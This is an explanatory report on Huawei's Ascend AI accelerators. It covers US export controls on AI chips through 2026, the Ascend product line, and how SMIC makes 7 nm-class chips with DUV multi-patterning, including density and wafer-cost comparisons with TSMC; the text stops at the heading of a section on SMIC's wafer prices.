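# Huawei Ascend accelerators on SMIC's DUV-based 7 nm process as a substitute for leading-edge chips

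## The Ascend chips and the export controls behind them

Ascend is Huawei's family of AI accelerators, chips that do the large matrix calculations needed to train and run artificial intelligence models. Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and phones, is China's leading designer of such chips, and Ascend is the main Chinese alternative to the accelerators of the American company Nvidia. US export controls keep Nvidia's best accelerators out of China. TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that is the world's largest contract chipmaker, makes Nvidia's accelerators using extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light. Huawei's Chinese manufacturer, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), uses older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light because separate export controls on lithography tools prevent it from getting EUV machines. How well an Ascend can replace an Nvidia chip depends partly on this difference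 in manufacturing, and also on memory, networking, software and the number of chips Huawei can obtain.

### From wafer to chip

A chip factory prints the same circuit dozens or hundreds of times on a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 mm across. The wafer is then sawn into separate pieces called dies. Some dies have defects and do not work, and larger dies are more likely to have defects. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, puts the maximum size of a die at about 850 mm². Designers who want more silicon than that in one device have to place several dies side by side.

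An accelerator has two main kinds of die. The compute die, or logic die, does the arithmetic. Memory dies store the numbers that make up the AI model and supply them to the compute die, which sits idle when they arrive too slowly. The leading accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory dies stacked on top of one another and placed right beside the compute die. The stack and the compute die both rest on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon with thousands of fine wires running through it. The finished device is called a package. People use "chip" for either a die or a package, but product names such as Ascend 910C and Nvidia H100 refer to packages. The distinction matters when counting them, since each 910C has two compute dies and two million compute dies therefore make only one million 910Cs.

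A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing technology. Node names such as "7 nm" once referred to a real dimension on the chip but are now just labels. SMIC has had three 7 nm-class processes, N+1, N+2 and N+3, each fitting more transistors in the same area than the last. Some analysts consider N+3 closer to 5 nm.

Makers state an accelerator's speed in FLOPS, arithmetic operations per second. A modern chip reaches hundreds of teraFLOPS (trillions) or a few petaFLOPS (PFLOPS, thousands of trillions). The speed depends on the number format: FP16 stores each number in 16 bits, FP8 in eight and FP4 in four. Shorter numbers are less precise, but a chip that supports them can process more per second.

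### The American controls, 2019 to 2025

TSMC originally manufactured the Ascend. Huawei launched its first large accelerator, the Ascend 910, in August 2019, three months after the US Commerce Department had placed the company on its Entity List, which requires American suppliers to get a licence before selling to it. TSMC could keep supplying Huawei because it was a foreign company. In May 2020 the department extended the licence requirement to foreign factories that made chips to Huawei's designs using American tools or software, which all advanced factories rely on. TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders and made its last deliveries in mid-September 2020, two years before the US restricted sales of AI chips to China as a whole. Huawei moved the Ascend to SMIC, although it later obtained TSMC-made dies through an intermediary.

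The controls of October 2022 instead cut Chinese buyers off from Nvidia's best chips. They used a score, now called total processing performance (TPP) in US rules, that multiplies a chip's peak rate in trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs roughly 2,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers (FP8), which gives it a score of about 15,800. Sellers needed a licence for any chip that both scored 4,800 or more and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more, which included the H100 and its predecessor, the A100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept the same processing speed but exchanged data with other chips more slowly.

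In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the condition on links between chips and added a limit on processing performance per unit of die area, which brought the A800 and H800 under the controls. Nvidia's next product for China was the H20, which had about 15% of the H100's processing performance but more memory. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the same round also put two of Huawei's domestic rivals in advanced chip design and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, on the Entity List. Foundries then needed a licence to supply them.

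In April 2025 the US government imposed a licence requirement on Nvidia's H20. In August the Trump administration announced that Nvidia could sell the chip to approved Chinese buyers in return for 15% of the proceeds, but no regulation followed, and Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia had booked no H20 revenue from China in its latest quarter. By then China was also resisting the chip, and its internet regulator had summoned Nvidia at the end of July over alleged security risks. H20 sales in the quarter that ended in October were only about $50 million, according to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's earnings call.

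### The H200 and the position in December 2026

In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a far stronger chip with the H100's compute die and more memory. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, put this into effect on 15 January 2026. The bureau now reviews licence applications case by case instead of presuming it will refuse them, provided that the chip scores below 21,000 TPP and has memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 qualifies, at about 15,800 TPP and 4,800 GB/s, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips do not. The B300, for example, has a memory bandwidth of 8,000 GB/s. Exporters may ship China at most half as many units as they have shipped to customers in the United States, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test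 each shipment. Chips made in Taiwan must therefore enter the United States first, where they incur a 25% tariff, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Through this tariff the government collects the quarter of revenues that Trump had announced as a condition of the deal.

Washington approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. China's own import restrictions then became the tighter limit. The first H200s entered the mainland in August 2026 under import licences that China granted case by case. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Washington allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Chinese officials reportedly wanted the companies to use the few H200s they received for training and to prefer Chinese processors for inference, the running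 of finished models.

Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in early November without Chinese import approval (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper data-centre chips, which include the H200, to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). Sales in the quarter just ended were $2.4 billion.

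The stockpile figure of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with that revenue. At $20,000 each, a low price for an H200, they would have cost $12 billion, while $2.4 billion would have bought 120,000. Purchases in earlier quarters, or sales that Nvidia books to other countries, might explain part of the difference. Either way, the number of licensed H200s in use in mainland China is probably in the tens of thousands.

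Chinese companies have had two other legal routes to Nvidia's technology. One is to buy weaker hardware. Reuters also found, in a report carried by AsiaOne, that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which fall below the American limits, at a combined list price above $35 billion. The other is to rent. In May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) restated in guidance that a company headquartered in China needs a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world, but such a company could still rent time on chips that somebody else owned. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 narrows that route. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), sellers now need a licence to supply a data centre if they know that it will provide Chinese-headquartered companies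 with more than 12 million TPP in total, equivalent to about 760 H100s. Data centres already above that limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.

As of December 2026, Beijing's import policy contributes as much to demand for Ascends as Washington's export policy does, and Huawei cannot meet that demand. An eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan on mainland China's unofficial market in October, about three times its price a year earlier. Huawei recently raised the price of its newest accelerator, the Ascend 950DT, by 60% and blamed tight component supply (Bloomberg, *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*, The Straits Times, 2026).

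### The Ascend family

Huawei set out its current series in September 2025, and TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025) gives the dates. At its annual conference, Huawei Connect, on 17 September 2026, Huawei said the Ascend 960 would go on sale in 2027 but did not name a quarter; it had earlier planned the chip for the fourth. ABC News' *Huawei unveils new chip technologies* (2026) lists two further series, the 970 for 2028 and the 980 for 2029. In the table, the dies, memory and processes of the 910C and 950 chips, and the process of the 960, come from Epoch AI. The memory size of the 960 is the one Huawei gave in 2025.

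| Chip | Date | Compute dies | Maker and process | Memory | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910 | August 2019 | 1 | TSMC, 7 nm with EUV | 32 GB HBM | Training |
| Ascend 910B | 2023 | 1 | SMIC, 7 nm class; some dies from TSMC | 64 GB HBM | Training and inference |
| Ascend 910C | 2025 | 2 | SMIC, 7 nm class; many dies from TSMC | 128 GB HBM | Training and inference |
| Ascend 950PR | First quarter of 2026 | 2 | SMIC, N+3 | 128 GB, probably not true HBM | Prefill and recommendation systems |
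| Ascend 950DT | Fourth quarter of 2026 | 2 | SMIC, N+3 | 144 GB HBM | Decode and training |
| Ascend 960 | 2027 (announced) | Unconfirmed | SMIC, N+3 (expected) | 288 GB (2025 roadmap) | Training and inference |

The two 950s share a compute die but differ in memory, because inference has two stages with different needs. During prefill, the model processes the user's whole prompt at once and does a lot of arithmetic for each byte it reads from memory. During decode, it writes its answer piece by piece and rereads its stored numbers for every piece, so memory speed limits how fast it runs. The 950PR, meant for prefill, reads its memory at 1.6 terabytes per second (TB/s), and the 950DT, meant for decode, at 4 TB/s. Huawei can therefore save its scarce HBM for the 950DT.

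Huawei says each new generation doubles the computing power of the one before. If SMIC makes the 960 on the same process as the 950, as Epoch AI expects, most of that doubling has to come from more silicon in each package, either larger dies or more of them.

### Three meanings of "substitute"

A chip-for-chip comparison measures one Ascend package against one Nvidia package on computing speed, memory capacity and memory bandwidth. The result depends on which Nvidia chip a Chinese buyer could otherwise have bought. An Ascend looks strong against the H20 of 2024. But the H200, which the US government has been willing to license, has about twice the peak computing speed of an Ascend 950DT, and the banned Blackwell chips are even further ahead.

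A system built from weaker chips can match one built from stronger chips by using more of them, and Huawei has built its strategy on this. Its rotating chairman Xu Zhijun (Eric Xu) told Yicai Global, in *Huawei Expands Global AI Push With Super-Node Launch at MWC 2026* (2026), that "only by relying on super nodes and clusters" could China overcome the limits of its chip manufacturing. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascends in one fast network, while Nvidia's comparable system of the time joined 72 chips. A buyer cares whether the system finishes the job, what it costs and how much electricity it uses, and may not mind how many chips it contains.

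Across the whole country, total computing power depends on how much of the Nvidia computing that China goes without a year's output of Ascends can replace. Building a successful Ascend system does not show that Huawei can make enough chips to fill this gap. It can even make the gap harder to fill, because if a system needs five Ascends for every Nvidia chip, it uses up Huawei's limited supply five times as fast.

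The usual unit for adding up different chips is the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI calculates it by dividing a chip's TPP by that of an H100 and multiplying by the number of chips. An Ascend 950 delivers 1 PFLOPS in FP8, which gives it a TPP of 1,000 × 8 = 8,000, about half that of an H100. A million of them therefore count as roughly 500,000 H100-equivalents.

TPP multiplies a chip's operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it processes, so it can rank chips oddly. By a common estimate, the 910C reaches about 780 teraFLOPS in FP16, which gives it 12,480 TPP, nearly 0.8 of an H100's score. The 910C therefore outscores the newer 950, even though the 950 does more operations per second on any model that can run in FP8.

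The H100-equivalent doesn't account for memory. A 950PR and a 950DT count the same, yet the 950DT can read its memory two and a half times as fast, which makes it roughly that much faster in decode. The H20 counts as only about 0.15 of an H100, but it sold well in China because its memory bandwidth, 4 TB/s, was higher than the H100's. The unit also ignores networking, so 384 unconnected chips would count as much as 384 in a CloudMatrix. It ignores software too, which determines how much of the peak rate a program gets in practice. CANN, Huawei's software layer for programming Ascends, is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA, so Epoch AI thinks the unit probably overstates what Huawei's chips achieve in use.

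## How SMIC prints 7 nm circuits without EUV

The compute die in an Ascend has a layer of transistors under about a dozen layers of metal wiring, and SMIC prints every layer with light. A lithography machine, or scanner, shines light through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer. Lenses project a reduced image of the mask onto a wafer coated with light-sensitive resist. A chemical wash removes the resist where the light struck, and etching then cuts the pattern into the material underneath.

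SMIC's 193 nm light cannot print lines less than about 80 nm apart, measured center to center, in a single exposure. The densest layers of its newest process have lines 32 nm apart, so SMIC builds each of these layers in several steps, which costs more, takes longer and creates more chances for error than a single exposure.

### The resolution limit

One formula sets the finest pattern that a scanner can print in a single exposure:

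half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / NA

Pitch is the combined width of one line and one gap in a repeating pattern, and the half-pitch is half of that. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. The factor k1 covers everything else, including the mask design and the resist. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced scanners, gives 0.25 as the physical limit for k1.

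A lens working in air cannot have an NA above 1. Immersion scanners exceed this limit by putting water between the lens and the wafer, and the best DUV machines reach 1.35, according to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*. With a practical k1 of about 0.28, the half-pitch is 0.28 × 193 / 1.35 = 40 nm, and the pitch is 80 nm. Newport's *Deep UV Photolithography* also gives a typical line width of around 40 nm for a single immersion exposure. Even with a k1 of 0.25, the pitch would be just over 71 nm.

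EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, about one-fourteenth that of the 193 nm light used in immersion DUV machines. Standard EUV machines have a numerical aperture (NA) of only 0.33, but the shorter wavelength still lets them print much finer features. ASML slides from 2023, hosted by EUV Litho, list a half-pitch of 13 nm for these machines, equivalent to a pitch of 26 nm.

*Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), a teardown by the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the most detailed public measurements of SMIC's newest process, N+3. Ahmad and Wagner cut through a Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone processor made on N+3, and photographed the cross-sections with an electron microscope. A transistor on this process has thin upright ridges of silicon, called fins, and a gate that crosses over them to switch the current. Metal layers above the transistors, numbered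 from M0 upwards, wire them together.

The fins have a pitch of about 32 nm and the gates 57 nm. The four lowest metal layers have pitches of 32.5, 38, 40 and 44 nm. All six layers are too fine for a single DUV exposure, but a single EUV exposure could in principle print the lines of any of them. Layers M4 to M6 have pitches of 80 to 82 nm, as fine as a single DUV exposure allows, and the layers above are coarser. Only a minority of the chip's layers therefore need extra patterning, but those layers determine how tightly the transistors pack.

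### Splitting a pattern between two masks

The simplest way past the limit is litho-etch-litho-etch (LELE). Engineers split the layout of one layer between two masks, so that neighbouring lines are on different masks. They expose and etch the first set of lines at an 80 nm pitch, coat the wafer with fresh resist, and expose and etch the second set in the gaps, which reduces the pitch to 40 nm. A third round (LELELE) can make the pitch finer.

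The weakness of LELE is that the scanner has to place the second pattern precisely between the lines of the first. Engineers use the term "overlay" for the accuracy of this placement. If the lines and gaps should all be 20 nm wide and the second exposure lands 4 nm to one side, the gaps alternate between 16 and 24 nm. EEJournal (2014) notes that such small shifts also change the capacitance and impedance of the wires, so chip designers cannot model the combined lines as if one exposure had made them all.

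A variant called self-aligned LELE (SALELE) reduces the problem. Engineers etch the first set of lines, then coat the sides of those lines with a thin protective film. If the second exposure drifts towards one of them, the film still separates the new line from the old one, and the film's thickness sets the gap.

### Spacers that halve or quarter the pitch

Self-aligned double patterning (SADP) gets twice as many lines from a single exposure. The scanner prints a row of temporary ridges, called mandrels, at twice the final pitch. A machine then deposits an even film over the mandrels and the floor between them. A vertical etch removes the film from the floor and the tops of the mandrels but leaves it on their sides. Another etch removes the mandrels, leaving two thin walls, called spacers, in place of each one. The spacers serve as the stencil for etching the layer below. Mandrels at an 80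 nm pitch produce spacers at a 40 nm pitch, and no second exposure has to line up with the first.

Self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) repeats the cycle, using the first spacers as mandrels for a second, thinner set. Ahmad and Wagner concluded that SMIC makes the N+3 fins this way. The fin spacing in the processor cores alone was ambiguous, because designers leave out some fins and the remaining gaps vary. Fins in a block of on-chip memory follow a different sequence, and the only simple explanation that fit both was that SMIC prints mandrels at a 128 nm pitch, which the first spacers halve to 64 nm and the second to 32 nm.

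A DUV scanner can easily print a 128 nm pitch. The precision that N+3 fins need comes almost entirely from the machines that deposit and etch the films. M1, which Ahmad and Wagner think SMIC makes with one round of spacers, is harder for the scanner to print. Its 38 nm pitch requires mandrels at a 76 nm pitch, which lowers k1 to 0.27.

SAQP divides the mandrel pitch by four, so mandrels at a 76 nm pitch produce lines at a 19 nm pitch. *Two-Dimensional Metal Routing with SAQP-Class Patterning*, by the lithography blogger chentfred, gives 19 nm as the minimum for SAQP with immersion lithography. TSMC's 3 nm process has a minimum metal pitch of 23 nm. SMIC could therefore print lines that fine with immersion lithography, but turning long rows of identical lines into a circuit is harder.

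### Cutting the lines

Spacers produce unbroken parallel lines, but a circuit needs short segments in particular places. Engineers break the lines with further exposures through cut masks, which open small windows where a line should end. Cut masks have the same 80 nm limit as other DUV masks, so cuts closer together than that must go on separate masks. A dense layer whose lines needed only one exposure can therefore need three or four more for its cuts.

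An analysis on the industry website SemiWiki estimates the number of exposures for the four lowest metal layers from the size and spacing of breaks in the metal lines, as seen in images of opened chips. The table gives these estimates, which are not SMIC figures. They exclude the vias, the vertical connections between layers, which can need about as many masks as the lines.

| Layer | N+1 and N+2 (inferred) | N+3 (inferred) |
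|---|---|---|
| M0 | 4: SADP and 3 cuts | 4 or 5: SAQP and 3 or 4 cuts |
| M1 | 4: SADP and 3 cuts | 4: spacer patterning and 3 cuts |
| M2 | 3: SALELE (2 exposures) and 1 cut | 3: SALELE and 1 cut |
| M3 | 3: SALELE and 1 cut | 3: SALELE and 1 cut |
| Total | 14 | 14 or 15 |

The two analyses of N+3 differ on some details. SemiWiki lists M1 as SAQP, while Ahmad and Wagner read both M1 and M2 as SADP. TechInsights, a Canadian teardown firm, has reconstructed the complete set of masks in its *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*, but reserves the results for its customers.

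If the estimates are about right, moving from N+2 to N+3 added at most one exposure across these four layers. The larger change is the second round of spacers on M0, which adds deposition and etching steps but no scanner time.

M0 needs three or four cuts, depending on whether neighbouring lines are made of different materials. If they are, an etching gas can remove one line and leave the next intact. Each cut window can then overlap the neighbouring lines without damaging them, so it can be larger, and fewer masks are needed. SiCarrier, a Chinese chip-equipment maker, has patented a version that produces a 28 nm pitch with three DUV masks in all. In *SiCarrier's SAQP-Class Patterning Technique*, chentfred points out that three masks are enough only if designers keep the line breaks well apart. According to SemiWiki, four is more realistic unless customers accept such rules.

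### Where errors enter

Each added step can go wrong in its own way. Overlay error affects every layer with more than one mask, including layers made with spacers, because the cuts still have to land on the right lines. On M0, where the next line is only 32.5 nm away, a cut that lands too far off target leaves its own line partly connected or cuts into the neighbouring one.

Spacer steps introduce a different error, uneven spacing, which engineers call pitch walk. For illustration, if each N+3 fin is 6 nm wide, every gap should be 26 nm. Starting from a 128 nm pitch, this requires mandrels 38 nm wide and first spacers 26 nm thick. If the first spacers are 27 nm thick instead, the four gaps in each repeat become 27, 26, 27 and 24 nm. A 1 nm error in one film thus makes some neighbouring gaps differ by 3 nm, and the pattern repeats across the wafer. Errors in the mandrel width or the second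 spacer shift the gaps in other combinations. On a metal layer, the wires themselves can end up with uneven widths. Ahmad and Wagner measured M0 wires that alternate between 21.5 and 24 nm, which they took as a sign of SAQP.

The cuts can also come out the wrong shape. A cut on a dense layer has to be small enough to miss the neighbouring lines, and at that size a DUV scanner turns a rectangle on the mask into an ellipse or a circle on the wafer. A round cut through a straight line leaves pointed corners on the two ends, and if it lands off-centre, the line ends at a slant. TSMC had this problem when it tried to make the M0 layer of its 5 nm process with DUV alone. Its 2019 conference paper on the process includes an image of the attempt, which used five DUV exposures. The line ends are visibly ragged, even though the pitch was about 35 nm by SemiWiki's estimate, looser than the 28 nm that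 TSMC later produced with EUV.

N+3 works well enough for Huawei to sell phones with it, but Ahmad and Wagner found that the trenches holding its M0 wires narrow towards the bottom much more than those of M1 and M2 on the same chip. Some taper is deliberate because it helps copper fill the trench without leaving voids, but they attribute the extra taper to the tight pitch and to trenches that are deep for their width. TechInsights expected "significant yield challenges" from the tight metal pitch, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date*.

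### Three SMIC processes against TSMC's

SMIC's first 7 nm-class product was a 19.3 mm² cryptocurrency-mining chip made on its N+1 process. The chip's designer, MinerVa, said it had been in production since July 2021, according to SemiAnalysis' *China’s SMIC Is Shipping 7nm Foundry ASICs*. N+2 followed in 2023 with the Kirin 9000s, the processor in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone. In December 2025, TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* identified N+3 in the Kirin 9030.

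Analysts usually compare processes by transistor density, which they calculate from two measurements. Logic circuits are laid out in rows of standard cells, small ready-made building blocks that all have the same height. Multiplying the cell height by the gate pitch gives a unit of area. Angstronomics' *The Truth of TSMC 5nm* explains the standard mix, first proposed at Intel, which gives a weight of 60% to a small cell with four transistors in three gate pitches and 40% to a large one with 32 transistors in 19. The density is then

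(0.6 × 4/3 + 0.4 × 32/19) / (gate pitch × cell height) = 1.474 / (gate pitch × cell height).

For N+3, 1.474 / (57 nm × 228 nm) comes to 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, the figure that Ahmad and Wagner report.

They also measured TSMC's N6 in a cheap MediaTek phone processor. Nvidia uses TSMC's N3P, a refinement of N3E, for its Rubin chips. WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC N3, And Challenges Ahead* (2023) gives the dimensions of N3E. The N+1 figure is from Jones's *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean* (2022), but Jones did not publish exact pitches. The N+2 gate and metal pitches in the table are calculated from the percentage changes that Ahmad and Wagner give, and the N+2 density from the formula above.

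| Process | Gate pitch (nm) | Cell height (nm) | Minimum metal pitch (nm) | Density (million transistors per mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC N+1 | Same as TSMC 10 nm | Not published | Not published | 89 |
| SMIC N+2 | 63 | 252 | 40 | About 93 |
| SMIC N+3 | 57 | 228 | 32.5 | 113.4 |
| TSMC N7 (DUV only) | 57 | 240 | 40 | 90.6 |
| TSMC N6 (some EUV) | 57 | 240 | About 40 | 107.7 |
| TSMC N3E, basis of N3P | 48 | 143 | 23 | 215.6 (N3P: about 224) |

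SMIC's N+3 is slightly denser than TSMC's N6 and about half as dense as N3P. It is about 18% less dense than TSMC's original 5 nm process, which Angstronomics measured at 137.6 million transistors per mm², so the "5 nm" label some people give N+3 overstates its density.

SMIC has increased density partly by printing finer lines and partly by changing the layout of its cells, which engineers call design-technology co-optimisation. TSMC's N6 has the same gate pitch and cell height as its N7 but is 19% denser, because TSMC narrowed the insulating break between neighbouring cells from two gate widths to one. SMIC has used this narrower break since N+1. On N+3 it also uses only two fins per transistor, as N6's densest cells do, and places the gate contact directly above the working part of the transistor instead of to one side. Ahmad and Wagner did not find this contact placement in N6.

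Their teardown also gives an independent check on the density figures. The Kirin 9030's middle-sized processor core has almost the same design as its N+2 predecessor but is about 22% smaller in area. The measured pitches alone would give an 18% reduction, and tidier layout probably accounts for the rest.

SMIC's M0 pitch of 32.5 nm is tighter than the 36 nm in Intel's current Panther Lake processors, even though Intel makes them on its far more advanced 18A process. M0 carries only short connections within a cell, and Intel can use a looser pitch there because it has moved the power wiring to the back of the chip. SMIC needs a tight M0 to match the density of TSMC's N6, which TSMC reaches with a 40 nm pitch and no quadruple patterning.

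Density also does not measure speed or power use. Huawei's fastest core on the Kirin 9030 draws about 4.5 watts. At similar power, the main core of Apple's M1, a TSMC 5 nm chip from 2020, is 57% faster on integer work. Ahmad and Wagner attribute the gap partly to Huawei's core designs and partly to the process. They also found only one type of standard cell in the Kirin, while TSMC offers N6 customers both a compact cell and a larger, faster one with three fins per transistor. That choice may matter more for accelerators than for phones. Nvidia's H100, made on a process from TSMC's 5 nm family, averages only about 92 million transistors per mm² by Angstronomics' account, roughly the density that family's larger cells would give.

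### Which process each Ascend uses

TSMC made the original Ascend 910 on N7+, its first process to use EUV, and Huawei was the only N7+ customer. The use of EUV means the first Ascend was printed with more advanced technology than the versions SMIC makes today.

There is less evidence for later chips than for the Kirins. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* reports that SMIC is believed to make the 910B's compute die on N+1. Lockwood's *Ascend 910* says the 910C's dies are made on N+2, which can only apply to the dies that did not come from TSMC. Epoch AI places the 950 and 960 on N+3 and expects the 970 to move to N+4.

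TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (March 2026) argued that N+3 would not be viable for data-centre AI chips because it is new, relies on DUV and would yield too few working large dies. TrendForce likewise described N+2 as the domestic process with the best stability and yield. Each compute die in the 950 is about 400 mm², compared with roughly 140 mm² for the Kirin 9030 phone processor. But Epoch AI says the 950PR was in mass production in the first quarter of 2026. If Epoch's attribution of the chip to N+3 is correct, SMIC can make accelerators on that process, and TechInsights' objection is about how many it can make and at what cost.

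### TSMC's first 7 nm process used only DUV too

SMIC's method has a precedent in TSMC's N7 process, which entered production in 2018 with no EUV layers and was used to make Nvidia's A100. After TechInsights opened the Mate 60 Pro, Dick James pointed out in *China’s SMIC Plays 7 nm Card* that Intel had also made 7 nm-class chips without EUV. He expected longer production times and probably lower yields from DUV but saw no technical barrier at 7 nm. About three years after N7, SMIC's N+1 reached 89 million transistors per mm², within 2% of N7's density.

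The lack of EUV therefore can't by itself explain why SMIC has more trouble at 7 nm than TSMC had. The difference is partly due to SMIC's lack of experience. TSMC refined N7 on large orders from many customers, while SMIC has far fewer customers. Export controls also limit SMIC's access to foreign equipment and expertise.

SemiWiki suspects that SMIC's main problem on N+3 is controlling film thickness and etching during SAQP. The scanners are probably a smaller problem. SemiWiki counts at least nine of ASML's better immersion machines at SMIC, five of the model 2000i and four of the 2050i, and notes that TSMC and Intel developed their DUV-only processes on older models. The gate pitch also suggests a weakness outside lithography, since SMIC has reached 57 nm while Intel got to 54 nm without EUV. Jones had already read the wide gate pitch of N+1 as a sign that SMIC was struggling with the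 contacts and insulating spacers packed around each gate.

The lack of EUV matters more beyond 7 nm. TSMC switched to EUV for a few layers on N7+, used about three times as many EUV layers on its 5 nm process, and uses 19 on N3E by WikiChip Fuse's estimate. SMIC has to keep adding steps on every layer it shrinks. Ahmad and Wagner sketch a possible N+4 process with a 54 nm gate pitch and cells 198 nm high. Its density would be 137.8 million transistors per mm², about the same as TSMC's 5 nm process, in production since 2020. To wire such small cells, SMIC would have to tighten M2 to about 35 nm, which would require quadruple patterning. M1 would need it too unless SMIC accepted a less flexible layout.

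They estimate that a further step, N+5, could reach 163.6 million by moving power wiring and some transistor contacts to the back of the wafer. SMIC would have to thin each wafer and align new patterns on the back, which it has not yet done in production.

SMIC is looking for ways to limit the number of masks. A patent application it first filed in October 2024 describes a method for combining SAQP areas at a 24 nm pitch with LELE areas at pitches down to 38 nm in one layer. In *SMIC's SAQP + LELE Patterning Approach*, chentfred counts five masks, no more than the dense areas alone could need, because several masks serve both areas. The application gives little indication of whether the method would yield enough good dies.

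Forecasts differ on when China will have its own EUV machines. SemiWiki expects a DUV version of SMIC's N+4 process in 2027 or 2028 and an EUV version in 2028. Epoch AI thinks domestic EUV is unlikely before 2030 and that SMIC will get no further than 5 nm-class density this decade. TSMC plans to have its 1.6 nm-class process in production by 2028, so if Epoch AI is right, TSMC's process will remain about twice as dense as SMIC's. Huawei is trying to raise density without finer printing, by stacking one layer of logic on another, as it did in the Kirin 9050 Pro phone chip (TechNode, *Huawei unveils Kirin 9050 Pro chip*, 2026).

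## Wafer cost and wafer capacity at SMIC

Extra patterning steps make each wafer more expensive and reduce the number of wafers SMIC's machines can finish in a month. The lower output probably matters more for the Ascend, because Chinese chip designers have been willing to pay high prices for 7 nm wafers but cannot get enough of them.

### What one more pass adds

An extra exposure requires work on other machines as well as scanner time. Before the exposure, these machines coat the wafer with a hard mask, several underlayers and fresh resist. Afterwards, they develop, etch and clean the wafer, and engineers measure whether the new pattern is in the right place. *EUV Requirements Halved?* (Patel, Cozma and Ahmad, 2023) puts the full cycle at up to dozens of steps. A second exposure therefore nearly doubles the number of steps on a metal layer, and it needs its own photomask.

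Spacer patterning reduces the number of exposures, but it doesn't reduce the deposition and etching. In *Integrated self-aligned quadruple patterning flow for sub-7nm application* (2019), Liu, Thibaut and colleagues list high cost and long production time among its drawbacks compared with printing the pattern directly.

Applied Materials, an American toolmaker, has estimated that one EUV pass costs about $70 a wafer, plus $350 million of equipment for every 100,000 wafers of monthly capacity. Over five years of output, the equipment adds about $58 a wafer, bringing the total to nearly $130. Applied was promoting a machine that replaces some EUV passes, so it had a reason to choose high figures. Patel and colleagues wrote that their own numbers differed.

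The four lowest metal layers of SMIC's N+2 process take an estimated 14 DUV exposures and would take at least four with EUV. If a DUV exposure cost as much as an EUV exposure, the ten extra exposures would add about $1,300 to each wafer. A DUV exposure should cost less because the scanner is cheaper, but the spacer steps add costs that the exposure count doesn't include.

The additional passes also lengthen production. If each one takes a day, including the wait for a free machine, ten of them add ten days. SMIC's engineers then wait longer to find out whether a process change has raised the yield.

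### Would EUV be cheaper?

Fred Chen, who writes about lithography, argued on SemiWiki in 2023 that DUV is cheaper than EUV. He combined 2021 estimates of the relative cost of each type of pass with the passes that a typical layer needs at each process node. On these figures, two DUV exposures cost much less than one EUV exposure, and four DUV exposures cost less than two EUV exposures. Chen also cites estimates that two DUV exposures use half as much energy as one EUV exposure, and that four use just under 85% as much.

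Chen's result depends partly on how many cuts each layer needs. He assumes that at a 40 nm pitch EUV needs a separate cut exposure, as DUV does, because an EUV scanner blurs details smaller than about 25 nm. SMIC appears to need three cuts on each of its two lowest metal layers, so each layer takes four DUV exposures. By Chen's figures, that is still cheaper than two EUV exposures. But if an EUV scanner can print the lines and cuts together in one exposure, SMIC's four exposures replace only that one, and the saving may disappear.

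In a model from Korczynski's *Cost modeling 22nm pitch patterning approaches* (2018), DUV and EUV equipment cost about the same to own and run when all yield losses are set to zero. Korczynski still favoured EUV because it has lower defect losses and takes less time. At the model's 22 nm pitch, though, even EUV needs two exposures or a round of spacers. SMIC's tightest metal pitch is 32.5 nm, and a single EUV exposure could already print lines at a 32 nm pitch in 2017, according to *EUV lithography weighing the options for future logic and memory applications*, from the Belgian chip research centre imec. EUV would therefore have a larger advantage on SMIC's densest layer than in Korczynski's model.

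Chen compares only the cost of patterning a layer and leaves out the defects and delays that Korczynski considered decisive. SMIC may therefore pay little more than an EUV factory to process a 7 nm wafer, or even less, and still get fewer working chips from it. TSMC and Samsung could choose freely between EUV and DUV, and their first 7 nm processes with EUV used it for only five to seven layers, according to Jones (2020), in *SPIE 2020*.

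DUV compares less favorably with EUV on cost at 5 nm. Engineers cited by Asia Times in 2024 said that 5 nm chips made with DUV could cost several times as much as those made with EUV. That comparison is per chip, so it presumably includes the cost of poor yield.

### What SMIC charges

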